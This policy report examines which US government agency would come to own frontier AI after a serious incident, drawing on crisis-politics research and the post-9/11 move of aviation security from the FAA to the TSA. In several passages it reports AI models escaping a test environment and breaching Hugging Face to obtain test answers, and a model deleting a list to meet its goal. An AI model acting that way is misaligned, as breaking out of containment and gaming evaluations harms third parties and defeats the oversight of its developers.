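# Which government agency ends up owning frontier AI after a serious incident, and why it matters

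## What does it mean for an agency to own frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and companies' work to build them. Most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. Several US government agencies test their models, write standards for them or restrict who abroad may have them, but none is in charge. If a frontier model caused serious harm, someone in Washington would have to decide by the next day whether the model could stay online, who could examine it and how much to tell the public. No federal statute assigns those decisions to one office. The decisions would probably fall to whichever officials had a usable legal power and the president's attention, and those officials might not understand the model.

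In this report, an agency owns frontier AI if it has practical control of it, meaning the legal power, money, staff and access to decide what happens. Jurisdiction is narrower, covering only the formal legal authority of an agency or a congressional committee. An agency can have broad jurisdiction but no staff able to use it.

The closest thing to an owner is the Commerce Department's AI testing center. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (CyberScoop, 2026) called it the administration's main body for testing AI models. The center opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

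### The parts of ownership

A legal mandate lasts longest when Congress writes it into a statute. A president can create a weaker one by executive order, which the next president can cancel. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

An agency depends on others for its money. In June 2026, members of the House Science Committee tried to authorize more for CAISI but ran into a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Skilled staff are even harder to get than money, because people who can test a frontier model well can usually earn more by training one. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*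 puts the top of federal pay at around $250,000.

Companies control who has access to their unreleased models. Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit evaluator METR, told Congress in September 2026 that METR had investigated, at OpenAI's invitation, a hacking incident involving the company's models. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI tightly controls which testers see its unreleased models, and that nondisclosure agreements limit what they may discuss afterwards.

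In June 2026 the administration used export controls, an unexpected tool for stopping a release, to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, the legal publication Lawfare reported. Control over publishing assessments is a separate power, and the agency that tests the models may not have it. That same month, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI's testers from publishing their assessments.

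An agency also needs a sponsoring committee in Congress, whose members hold the hearings, draft the agency's statute and defend it against rivals. For CAISI that is the House Science Committee. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move CAISI, but the destinations it lists are all inside Commerce. Some lawmakers have talked of moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State departments. A move to the War Department would bring in the armed services committees, so committees have their own reasons to care which department houses CAISI.

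In practice, different groups can hold these parts. When the administration acted against Anthropic's models, Commerce had the legal power and CAISI had the technical staff, but Transformer found that the outcome came from a struggle among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI played only a minor part.

### Evaluations, alignment problems and serious incidents

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, often run before release. DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, tests both. It has 600 questions on chemistry that could serve good or bad ends, and Scale has run roughly 30 frontier models through it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On capability, models generally got about half the answers right, and the best about 67 percent. Scale's research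 lead, Madhu Sehwag, was more surprised by the result on tendency, which was that models still answered most of the questions they recognized as potentially dangerous.

An alignment problem occurs when an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a small example. A model asked to prevent sorting errors in a list did so by deleting the list. The article focuses on a much larger case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models, without human direction, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test.

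A serious incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system does enough harm to public safety, national security or essential services that the federal government has to respond. This adapts a working definition from *AI Incident Management*, a set of government workshop slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026). Raunak and Cihon put attacks on AI systems, such as model theft, in one category and "misuse or malfunction" in another, so a criminal getting a model's help with a bioweapon falls in the same category as a model gaming its own task.

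Deciding which agency should respond requires separating misuse from malfunction. When people use AI to attack, there is a culprit, and police, intelligence officers and network defenders already know roughly what to do. There may be no culprit when harm comes from the AI's own unintended behavior. The urgent question is then why the model behaved as it did, and its developer may be the only party with the records to answer it. In his June 2026 order on AI security, President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. It is hard to see whom that instruction applies to in the Hugging Face case.

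It is also not always clear at first which kind of incident has occurred. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had breached its systems, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). During those five days, the public could not tell whether a person had sent the agent, so an agency that took charge on the first day would have had to guess which kind of incident it was handling.

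### Which agency can do what

The Commerce Department has three of the relevant bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical standards, and its AI standards are voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements and can't demand access to a model or block its release. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, which are binding on companies. But those controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to judging whether a model is safe to use in the United States.

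The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence and code-making agency, is part of the Pentagon, which official documents have called the Department of War since September 2025. In June 2026, the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA a central role. The NSA director decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability and so count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then offer the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. They can also decline, since the order creates no licensing requirement. The NSA's power to compel applies instead to military and intelligence computer systems, on which it can impose security measures, as CNAS (2025) explained in a report on AI preparedness.

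CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is part of the Department of Homeland Security and does something similar for civilian government. It can act quickly through emergency directives, as in 2024, when it gave agencies two days to disconnect a widely used remote-access product after the maker disclosed a critical flaw. The directives apply to civilian executive agencies and the contractors who run systems for them, but CNAS notes that private companies are only encouraged to comply. So CISA could order a federal department to stop using a dangerous model, but it could not order the developer to withdraw it. Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA is also missing from that task force.

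The Energy Department has national laboratories with long experience in nuclear and other weapons-related science, and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, but it has no power over a model's release. The order's section on frontier models does not mention the department. A presidential memorandum three days later did give it a role in helping companies secure their data centers and AI technology, alongside the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

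Treasury is an odd choice because its usual work in this area is bank security. The June order nonetheless put it in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and made it one of three departments responsible for the voluntary framework on frontier models. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that Treasury lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks. The Congressional Research Service noted that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

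The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection and competition law. It can pursue a company that deceives customers about a product, but it does not approve AI models before release. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and has no regulatory power over AI developers. Both offices have nonetheless gained standing in AI policy. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the director, Jay Clayton, is also the White House "AI czar," and he and the commission's chairman lead the task force, which has 120 days to report on what the federal government's responsibility for AI should be.

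In the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, advise the president and coordinate the departments. They depend on other agencies for laboratories and for legal power over companies. Their advantage is proximity to the president, who has emergency powers that no agency can use alone.

Those powers only partly fit an AI incident. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets a president subpoena information from industry for national defense, and Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from AI developers. Its key provisions expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress had not renewed them a month later, according to CNAS. The main law on economic emergencies applies only to threats that originate substantially outside the United States. A foreign hacker using an American model might qualify, but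 it would be much harder to argue that the law covers an American model that went wrong in an American data center.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and placed it inside NIST, where it relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but they did not cover every frontier company. The Congressional Research Service notes that they also included no provision for telling the public what the tests found.

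On November 20, 2024, the institute announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists members from the Pentagon and the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to share expertise, build evaluations and run joint exercises in fields from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. TRAINS had no power over companies, but the institute chaired it, so on paper a small civilian office was leading the NSA and the weapons laboratories in AI testing. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA director makes the central decision, and NIST is one of the bodies to consult.

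The change of president put the institute at risk. It narrowly escaped large cuts in early 2025, and in May the administration was planning to rename it, as Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a final name without "Safety" in it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes its new mission. CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in government. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." It would also assess foreign models, including for backdoors and covert malicious behavior, and resist what the administration considered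 burdensome regulation by other governments.

It is unclear how much this changed the daily work. Transformer's sources said in July 2026 that CAISI had kept testing models much as it did under Biden. TRAINS also continued, and had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. The mission's wording still affects what staff can justify spending time on. It does not name unintended behavior by American models as a risk, though it does not forbid studying it.

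Lutnick could remake the center by announcement because no statute set out its duties, and CAISI still had no such statute in March 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it several tasks. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) urged the government to go further and designate it the lead agency on AI risks, but warned that the plan left questions of legal authority open. Early in 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, announced plans for a bill to make CAISI's work permanent, MeriTalk reported. A statute would make the center harder to abolish or redirect, but developers could still ignore it unless the text also gave it power over them, which a bill that only codified its existing duties would not do.

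### Defense, commerce and regulatory ownership

Defense ownership means control by the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The classified test of cyber capability in Executive Order 14409 is already part of that control.

Commerce ownership means the Commerce Department controls frontier AI through voluntary testing, technical standards and export controls. In May 2025, Lutnick said of the voluntary testing that companies want somewhere to have a model checked and that "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

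An agency has regulatory ownership of frontier AI if its main legal duty is safety and it can set binding rules, inspect and penalize. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. According to Lawfare, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, has proposed treating models like new drugs, with proof of safety before release. No federal body has such a role for frontier AI. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license independent auditors for the frontier companies, but the companies would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

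## How does a crisis move authority between agencies?

A serious incident could settle whether a defense, commerce or regulatory agency ends up owning frontier AI. Political scientists have studied how crises moved authority over other subjects between agencies, mostly one stage at a time, and their findings together suggest a rough sequence. After an event, officials compete to describe it. Whoever has usable powers acts first, while blame weakens the agency that was in charge. The president then reorganizes by order, and Congress later confirms, changes or reverses the result. Many events never get past the first stage or two.

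### An event opens a window

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people working in US health and transport policy to learn why governments suddenly take up problems they have long ignored. He concluded that problems, proposed solutions and the political mood develop largely independently. A disaster can open a "policy window", a usually brief period when someone can bring the three together. The solution adopted is often one that someone had already prepared, so a transfer of authority after a crisis may follow a plan drawn up for other reasons.

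Kingdon's term "focusing event" covered disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, limits the term to disasters and crises. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, harmful, concentrated on a particular community, and known to policymakers and the public at the same time. An AI incident might not meet the last condition, since a developer could know about it well before anyone else and use the time to prepare an account of it.

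Nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His model related attention to deaths and damage, media coverage and the number of groups speaking up, and it worked better for earthquakes than for hurricanes. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare attribute this to there being more politics around earthquakes. Kingdon had found, according to MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, that crises affected transport policy more than health policy, partly because the harm in transport was more concentrated. If that holds for AI, one attack that shuts down a hospital network would be more likely to open a window for policy change than small errors spread across millions of users.

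Birkland has since revised part of the theory. His earlier work implied that a disaster helps people learn what the real problem was. He now thinks a large event becomes a symbol, and that groups give it whatever meaning suits the policy they already wanted.

### Officials compete to describe it

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied what happens when one of those meanings prevails. They use the term "policy monopoly" for a group of agencies, congressional committees and businesses that controls an issue for years while outsiders leave it alone. The monopoly depends on a favorable public understanding of the issue. When that understanding changes, other agencies and committees can claim a role, and the monopoly can collapse quickly. The issue then has a new venue, meaning that a different institution decides it.

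*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for their best-known book, describes tracking eight American issues over decades of the twentieth century through magazines, newspapers and congressional records. The issues include nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and auto safety. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity almost free, and twenty years later they thought it dangerous. These cases are good evidence that new descriptions of an issue and new venues tend to arrive together, but weaker evidence that the description causes the move, because a change of venue can also bring in people who describe the issue differently. *Nuclear Energy* (2006), a working paper that applied the theory to British nuclear power, found partial support for it along with some weaknesses.

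People who agree on the facts of a crisis may still disagree on the remedy. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) describes a lending scandal in 1950 and 1951 at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties found that outsiders had influenced its loans. Most Democrats wanted to put the agency under a single administrator, while Republicans called it part of an "influence racket" and wanted to abolish it. An AI incident would leave more room for argument, because the same event could be described as a cyberattack, a defective product or a model that its developer failed to control. The first description favors the NSA and CISA, and the second favors a regulator. The third favors whoever can examine the model, which today mostly means the developer and CAISI.

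### Whoever has usable powers acts first

Officials usually describe a crisis in terms of their own jobs. Graham Allison made the classic case for this in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that a government's decision is often a bargain among officials with different responsibilities, information and powers, so it may match nobody's original plan. Large organizations also tend to propose options they have already prepared. In 1962 the Air Force told President Kennedy that it could not be sure an air strike would destroy every missile, which strengthened the case for a naval blockade.

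That evidence comes from one crisis, and critics have questioned how much the bargaining mattered. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that the president picks these officials and decides whose advice counts. His objection is a good reason to treat the president's wishes as a separate factor, since a department with the best-prepared plan can still lose to one the president favors.

In the first days of a crisis, an agency's existing powers matter most because a new law takes months. Those powers don't have to fit the problem well, as the administration showed when it used export controls against Anthropic. Staff matter too. An agency that handles the first emergency also gains records, contacts and experience that its rivals lack.

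Some agencies don't want the work, however. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson argued that agencies build cultures around a core task and will often resist new tasks that conflict with it, even ones that bring money. A review of the book by the policy consultant davekasten gives several of Wilson's examples. The Social Security Administration was good at sending checks to retired people, and its morale collapsed when it had to judge who was disabled enough to qualify for benefits. The FBI did not want money for narcotics work, which its agents could never finish the way they could solve a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give up the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget.

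Wilson offered these as descriptions and doubted that anyone would ever produce a general theory of organizations. They still suggest that an agency has to want the job as well as have the experts for it. An agency might also accept a broad subject and neglect the parts that suit it least. Birkland's work on Hurricane Katrina, listed in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, found that the turn toward homeland security after September 11 had drawn attention away from natural disasters and weakened the government's ability to handle them. A cyber agency that took over frontier AI could similarly neglect alignment problems because it was busy with hackers.

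### Blame weakens the old owner

According to Birkland, some advocates respond to a disaster by calling it a policy failure and claiming that their own proposal would have prevented it or reduced the harm. An agency's rivals can use this argument to seek control of its work. Even fair-minded politicians find it hard to judge how much a single failure should count against an agency. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis model this judgment as learning from few observations. In their model, politicians end an agency only after they have learned something about it, so a new agency's risk of being ended should rise at first and then fall. By that reasoning, an early failure might hurt CAISI badly, because few members of Congress know much else about it.

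Blame doesn't always move authority. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, President Carter's investigating commission sharply criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commissioners and gave the chairman more power. Unlike nuclear power, frontier AI has no single agency responsible for it, so public anger might fall on the developer, or on the White House for leaving so much to voluntary agreements. In that case, the government would be more likely to create a new power than to transfer an existing one between agencies.

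### The president reorganizes by order

An executive order is quick, but it can only use powers that the president or an agency already has. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) sets out the limits. If Congress has given a duty to a bureau in one cabinet department, the president can't move it to another department without a new statute. But if Congress gave the power to the president personally, the president can assign it to almost any senior official and take it back at any time. Presidents have sometimes handed their economic emergency powers to the Treasury this way.

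Department heads can often rearrange their own offices too. The Secretary of Homeland Security moved the air marshals out of the Transportation Security Administration in 2003, and the department moved them back two years later. But a president alone can't close an agency that Congress created. When the Nixon administration tried to shut down the Office of Economic Opportunity in 1973, a federal court stopped it.

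Between 1932 and 1984, Congress periodically let presidents submit plans to reorganize agencies, most of which took effect unless Congress voted them down. Presidents submitted more than 100, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025), and used them to create the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a vote by one house of Congress could not overturn an executive action, and the president's power to submit plans lapsed the next year. Two bills introduced in February 2025 would revive that power but require Congress to approve each plan.

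Because CAISI has no statute, a president has more freedom over model testing than over most regulation. Creating power over private companies by executive order is much harder. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) describes how President Roosevelt set up the Fair Employment Practices Commission, the first federal agency against racial discrimination, when Congress would not. The commission could investigate complaints in the defense industries but could not prosecute. A bill to put it in statute, with the power to order employers to stop discriminating, died in committee. Executive Order 14409 has a similar gap, since developers can decline to take part.

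Congress can refuse to fund an agency it dislikes, but by the time it does, the agency may have supporters. President Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order after Congress had failed to act. When Congress wrote a statute for it, the Peace Corps already had 362 staff in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries. A president who puts frontier AI in a particular agency after an incident could make that choice hard to reverse by letting the agency start work.

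### Congress confirms, changes or reverses it

A statute takes longer to pass, and more people get to shape it. Terry Moe argued that they shape it partly out of fear of one another. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) explains that the groups in power know they may lose the next election, so they write protections into an agency's design, such as fixed terms for its leaders or detailed instructions in law. Moe also argued that an agency's opponents usually have enough votes to demand a compromise, which they use to weaken the agency's design. He concluded that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective," as quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' reading notes.

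Amy Zegart doubted that this account works for national security. *Flawed by Design* (1999), Zegart's history of the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council, argues that few interest groups care about such agencies and that members of Congress win few votes by attending to them. The president and the existing departments therefore shape them, and the departments protect their own turf. The argument rests on only three agencies from the same period. But if Zegart is right, describing an AI incident as a national security matter would reduce Congress's role in the outcome as well as favor the Pentagon.

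Agencies created by statute last longer. Howell and Lewis examined 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995, more than half of them by executive action. Those created by legislation lasted 17.6 years on average, compared with 8.8 for those created by executive order and 12.1 for those created by departmental order. These averages are rough because many of the agencies still existed when the data ended. Lewis's later study accounted for this and for each agency's size and function. It found that agencies created by statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive fifteen years and 20 to 30 points more likely to survive fifty.

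The NSA is an exception. Presidential action created it in 1952, and it has outlived many agencies that Congress created. A statute doesn't always protect an agency, either. Lewis found that 251 of the 426 agencies created since 1946 had ended by the end of 1997, and that a change of party in Congress or the White House was one of the main causes. The ended agencies' work usually went to another agency. Agencies that were only renamed or moved whole don't count as ended, so by this measure CAISI, which has been renamed twice, has survived.

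How long an agency lasts also depends on its type. Lewis estimated in 2004 that a regulatory agency had about a 48 percent chance of lasting fifty years, roughly double that of other agencies. Agencies also tended to last longer if their leaders had fixed terms or their members had to come from both parties. Those protections may be weaker now. *Declaration of No Independence*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a February 2025 order that claimed presidential control over independent agencies. The order followed three Supreme Court decisions since 2010 that had cut back limits on firing officials.

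Congressional committees help make an agency created by statute hard to abolish. Its opponents have to persuade the committee that oversees it, the committee that funds it, both chambers and the president. An agency created by order usually has no oversight committee to defend it. Members also have a reason to support transfers that expand their own committee's jurisdiction and oppose those that shrink it.

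### Six factors and how they could be wrong

These stages suggest six factors that help decide where authority goes, and they matter at different times. For example, legal powers that an agency can already use matter most in the first hours, while committees may not matter for a year. An agency can therefore run the emergency response and still lose authority over the subject later.

| Factor | What it predicts | What would count against it |
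|---|---|---|
| How the harm is described | Authority moves toward the agency whose usual work fits the accepted description | Authority moves before any description wins, or to an agency that doesn't fit it |
| Who has legal power ready | An agency that can already give binding orders acts first and keeps a leading role | An agency with no such power takes charge, or the first to act soon loses the lead |
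| Who has the staff | Authority goes to an agency whose people can do the work and want it | An agency with no experts wins and hires them afterwards |
| Who is blamed | The blamed agency loses work to a rival | The blamed agency keeps its work, or gains money and power |
| What the president wants | The president's choice wins wherever no new statute is needed | Departments or advisers defeat the president's stated choice |
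| Which congressional committees gain | Congress confirms moves that enlarge powerful committees' jurisdiction and resists the rest | Powerful committees give up jurisdiction without a fight |

Three Mile Island already counts against the prediction about blame. To test the prediction about the president, researchers need a statement or draft plan from before the decision that shows what the president wanted. If they infer this from the president's eventual orders, the prediction can never fail.

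### Do most disasters change anything?

The main objection to this account is that most disasters don't move authority between agencies. Historians of reorganization start from cases in which authority moved and look back for the crisis that caused it. They almost always find one, but they miss the many similar crises after which every agency kept its authority.

The best evidence for the objection comes from natural disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the disasters that 85 countries suffered from 2007 to 2011 with the policy changes they reported from 2011 to 2015. All 85 had agreed to improve their disaster policies. The study measured events, deaths, people affected and economic losses against each country's long-term averages. Most countries reported that their policies had improved, but those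 hit unusually hard reported no more improvement than the rest. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative. Earlier research, mainly on single cases or small groups of them, had produced mixed results.

Individual countries varied widely. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses far above their averages. Chile then reported the second-largest improvement of the 85 countries, while Japan reported none after the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Nohrstedt and colleagues conclude that political factors must explain such differences, because the size of the disaster doesn't explain them.

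The study is strong evidence against the idea that a big enough disaster forces a government to change, but it is weaker evidence about whether authority moves. Countries graded themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and education, and a country can move a subject between agencies without changing its grade. In 2012, for example, Japan took nuclear safety away from the ministry that also promoted nuclear power and gave it to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority. A disaster can also change the law without moving authority. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed a major new law on oil pollution, but the Coast Guard kept leading the response to spills at sea. There seems to be no comparable count of how often disasters move authority between agencies, so nobody can give a reliable figure for the chance that an AI incident would.

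Birkland now accepts much of the objection. He writes that an event may produce no change, and that it can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but does not create new policies by itself. The six factors are compatible with this because they concern where authority goes if it moves. The selection problem still affects them, since with six factors and only a handful of well-known cases, at least one factor will seem to explain almost any result. The most useful cases are therefore those in which the factors pointed to different agencies, and those like Three Mile Island in which a transfer seemed likely but did not happen.

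Authority also moves between agencies without a disaster. In his second term, President Truman sent Congress 41 reorganization plans, and the Congressional Research Service links 36 of them to a commission on government efficiency. A change of president led to CAISI's new name and mission in 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face incident.

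## Why did aviation security leave the FAA after 9/11?

On September 11, 2001, 19 members of al Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the part of the Transportation Department that regulates flying, was then responsible for airport security. Ten weeks later, Congress created a new agency to take over that responsibility.

### Screening before September 2001

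Before 9/11, the FAA wrote the security rules, but airlines ran the checkpoints. The FAA had required them to do so since 1973, after a run of hijackings, and they generally hired private companies to staff the checkpoints. Mead (2003), then the Transportation Department's inspector general, said in *Statement Before the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States* that airlines typically gave the contract to the lowest bidder and that screeners usually got only the required 15 hours of training.

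Auditors had published warnings for years. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Security* (2000) that screeners missed 13 percent of test objects, such as guns, in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987. It blamed much of this on turnover, which averaged more than 125 percent a year at 19 large airports. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25 an hour while a fast-food restaurant in the same building paid $7. Mead's office tested access to secure areas at eight major airports in 1998 and 1999. Its testers got in 68 percent of the time and boarded aircraft 117 times.

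In 1996 Congress told the FAA to start certifying screening companies. The agency published a notice in 1997, withdrew it in 1998 and reissued it in 2000. It was ready to issue the final rule in the week of September 10, 2001.

Better screeners might not have stopped the hijackers, though. The FAA worried mainly about bombs, and its guidelines let passengers carry knives with blades under four inches. Checks before the checkpoint flagged all five hijackers of American Airlines Flight 77 as possible risks, three because a computer program chose them and two because they had given inadequate identification. But under FAA rules, a flag led only to precautions with a passenger's checked bags, according to the 9/11 Commission staff's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*.

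### The FAA's double role

Those investigators blamed the FAA's slow rulemaking on its conflicting missions to regulate and promote the industry. The 1958 law that created the agency gave it both missions, and the conflict drew criticism after a ValuJet airliner crashed in May 1996, according to FLYING Magazine's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*.

One problem with this explanation is that Congress removed promotion of the airline industry from the FAA's mandate in 1996, five years before the attacks, according to Vote Smart's *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996*. Yet *Adaptation*, a section of the 9/11 Commission's final report, still refers to a "sometimes conflicting mandate." The change in law was incomplete. The U.S. Code (2011) ranked safety and security highest but still required the FAA's head to consider "encouraging and developing" civil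 aeronautics.

The wording probably mattered less than the fact that airlines paid for screening and bore the cost of delays. A longtime FAA security official told the 9/11 Commission that the airlines' approach to security rules was to "decry, deny and delay." Airlines had long said that matching every checked bag to a passenger on board would bring domestic flights to a standstill. After the attacks they chose bag matching over the other options they were offered, and Mead observed that the flights kept running. *Three Recent FAA Aviation Security Regulations Failed to Adequately Protect Public*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, concluded that the FAA had weakened all three rules under industry pressure and missed Congress's deadlines for two. An agency can evidently keep protecting an industry after Congress stops telling it to, which is a reason to be wary of the Commerce Department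 both promoting American AI companies and testing their models.

### Two bills and a new agency

Both houses of Congress wanted to take security away from the FAA, but they disagreed about who should have it. On October 11 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to put federal screeners under the Attorney General because it saw hijacking as a law enforcement problem. The House bill, which President Bush supported, kept security in the Transportation Department under a new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and let contractors do the screening. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack* describes the compromise, which created the TSA as the House proposed but required federal screeners at all but five airports.

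On November 19 Bush signed the final version, the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001). It gave TSA three months to take over from the FAA and a year to put federal screeners in airports. It also required machines to screen every checked bag for explosives by December 31, 2002. TSA's head could issue urgent security rules without public comment or a cost-benefit analysis, so the agency could avoid the process that had delayed the FAA for years. A board of senior officials from other departments could overturn those rules.

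TSA hired more than 60,000 employees, though the FAA had estimated that federal screening would take 28,000. It met the deadline for screeners and, in Mead's judgment, mostly met the one for baggage. Aviation security moved again on March 1, 2003, when TSA and 21 other agencies became part of the new Department of Homeland Security.

The FAA kept responsibility for aviation safety, including aircraft certification. It also wrote the new rules on cockpit doors and the guidance for training crews to handle hijackers. Congress saw that a security measure could make an aircraft less safe, so if the FAA warned that a TSA measure could affect airworthiness, TSA could proceed only with the Transportation Secretary's approval.

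The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency with no power to regulate, also kept its job of investigating crashes. TSA had to give "great weight" to the board's views on safety. The board hands the lead to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chairman, decides that a crash was probably a deliberate crime. Investigators can usually tell from the wreckage and flight recorders whether a crash was an accident or a crime. The Hugging Face breach would have been harder to assign, because for five days the public did not know whether a person was behind it.

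### Did screening get better?

Mead told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that security was "noticeably and demonstrably much tighter" than before the attacks, but the aviation consultant Michael Boyd told Salon (2004) that "the flaws are still there."

The best-known test results came out in June 2015, when ABC News reported that undercover teams from the Homeland Security inspector general had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The department reassigned TSA's acting head within hours.

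The 96 percent failure rate in 2015 isn't comparable to the 20 percent rate in 1987. The older tests used standard objects that screeners knew how to recognize, while the 2015 teams were trying to beat the system. The choice of test had also affected the FAA's own statistics. In 1999 the agency ran more of the easy tests and fewer with realistic bombs, then combined the results and reported progress, but GAO found there had been no progress.

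Tests like these measure whether screeners can find a particular object on a particular day, but not how many attackers the checkpoints deterred or whether an attacker who got a weapon through could still take over an aircraft with a locked, reinforced cockpit door. The absence of another September 11 doesn't prove that screening works either. According to the 9/11 Commission's staff, many officials before the attacks took a decade without a domestic hijacking as proof that it did.

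The FAA had expected federal screening to cost about $1.8 billion a year, but by December 2001 estimates for everything in the new law had reached $5 billion. By 2024 TSA's budget was more than $10 billion a year, although that figure reflects inflation and covers work besides screening. The agency is still large. During a government shutdown in March 2026, more than 61,000 of its employees, about 95 percent, had to work without pay, according to TSA (2026). The White House's 2027 budget would begin returning airport screening to private companies.

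The public saw the 2015 results only because someone leaked them. Since 1997 the FAA had treated its test results as "sensitive security information," a label for unclassified material that the government may withhold because its release could endanger passengers. The 2001 law gave TSA the power to use the label. It also deleted the word "air" from a clause about the safety of passengers in air transportation, so TSA could also use the label for trains, buses and ships. A 2004 regulation extended the label to port and ship security. In 2014, staff of the House oversight committee concluded that TSA had applied the label to some material to avoid releasing it, and had released other material against the advice of its own specialists.

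There is a real case for keeping audit results secret because, as the 9/11 Commission's staff pointed out, unclassified audits had shown the system's weaknesses to anyone planning an attack. But two decades of published failures had also given Congress its evidence for change. If TSA withholds its results, travelers can't tell whether the new system works better than the old one.

### Was the merger meant to weaken other work?

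Bush at first opposed a department of homeland security, preferring a White House coordinator, Tom Ridge. According to the Wilson Center, his budget director argued that making Ridge answer to Congress would put the war on terrorism under "a committee of 535 people." In June 2002 Bush proposed a department far larger than anyone else had suggested. Congress passed the Homeland Security Act that November, combining 22 agencies and their nearly quarter of a million employees.

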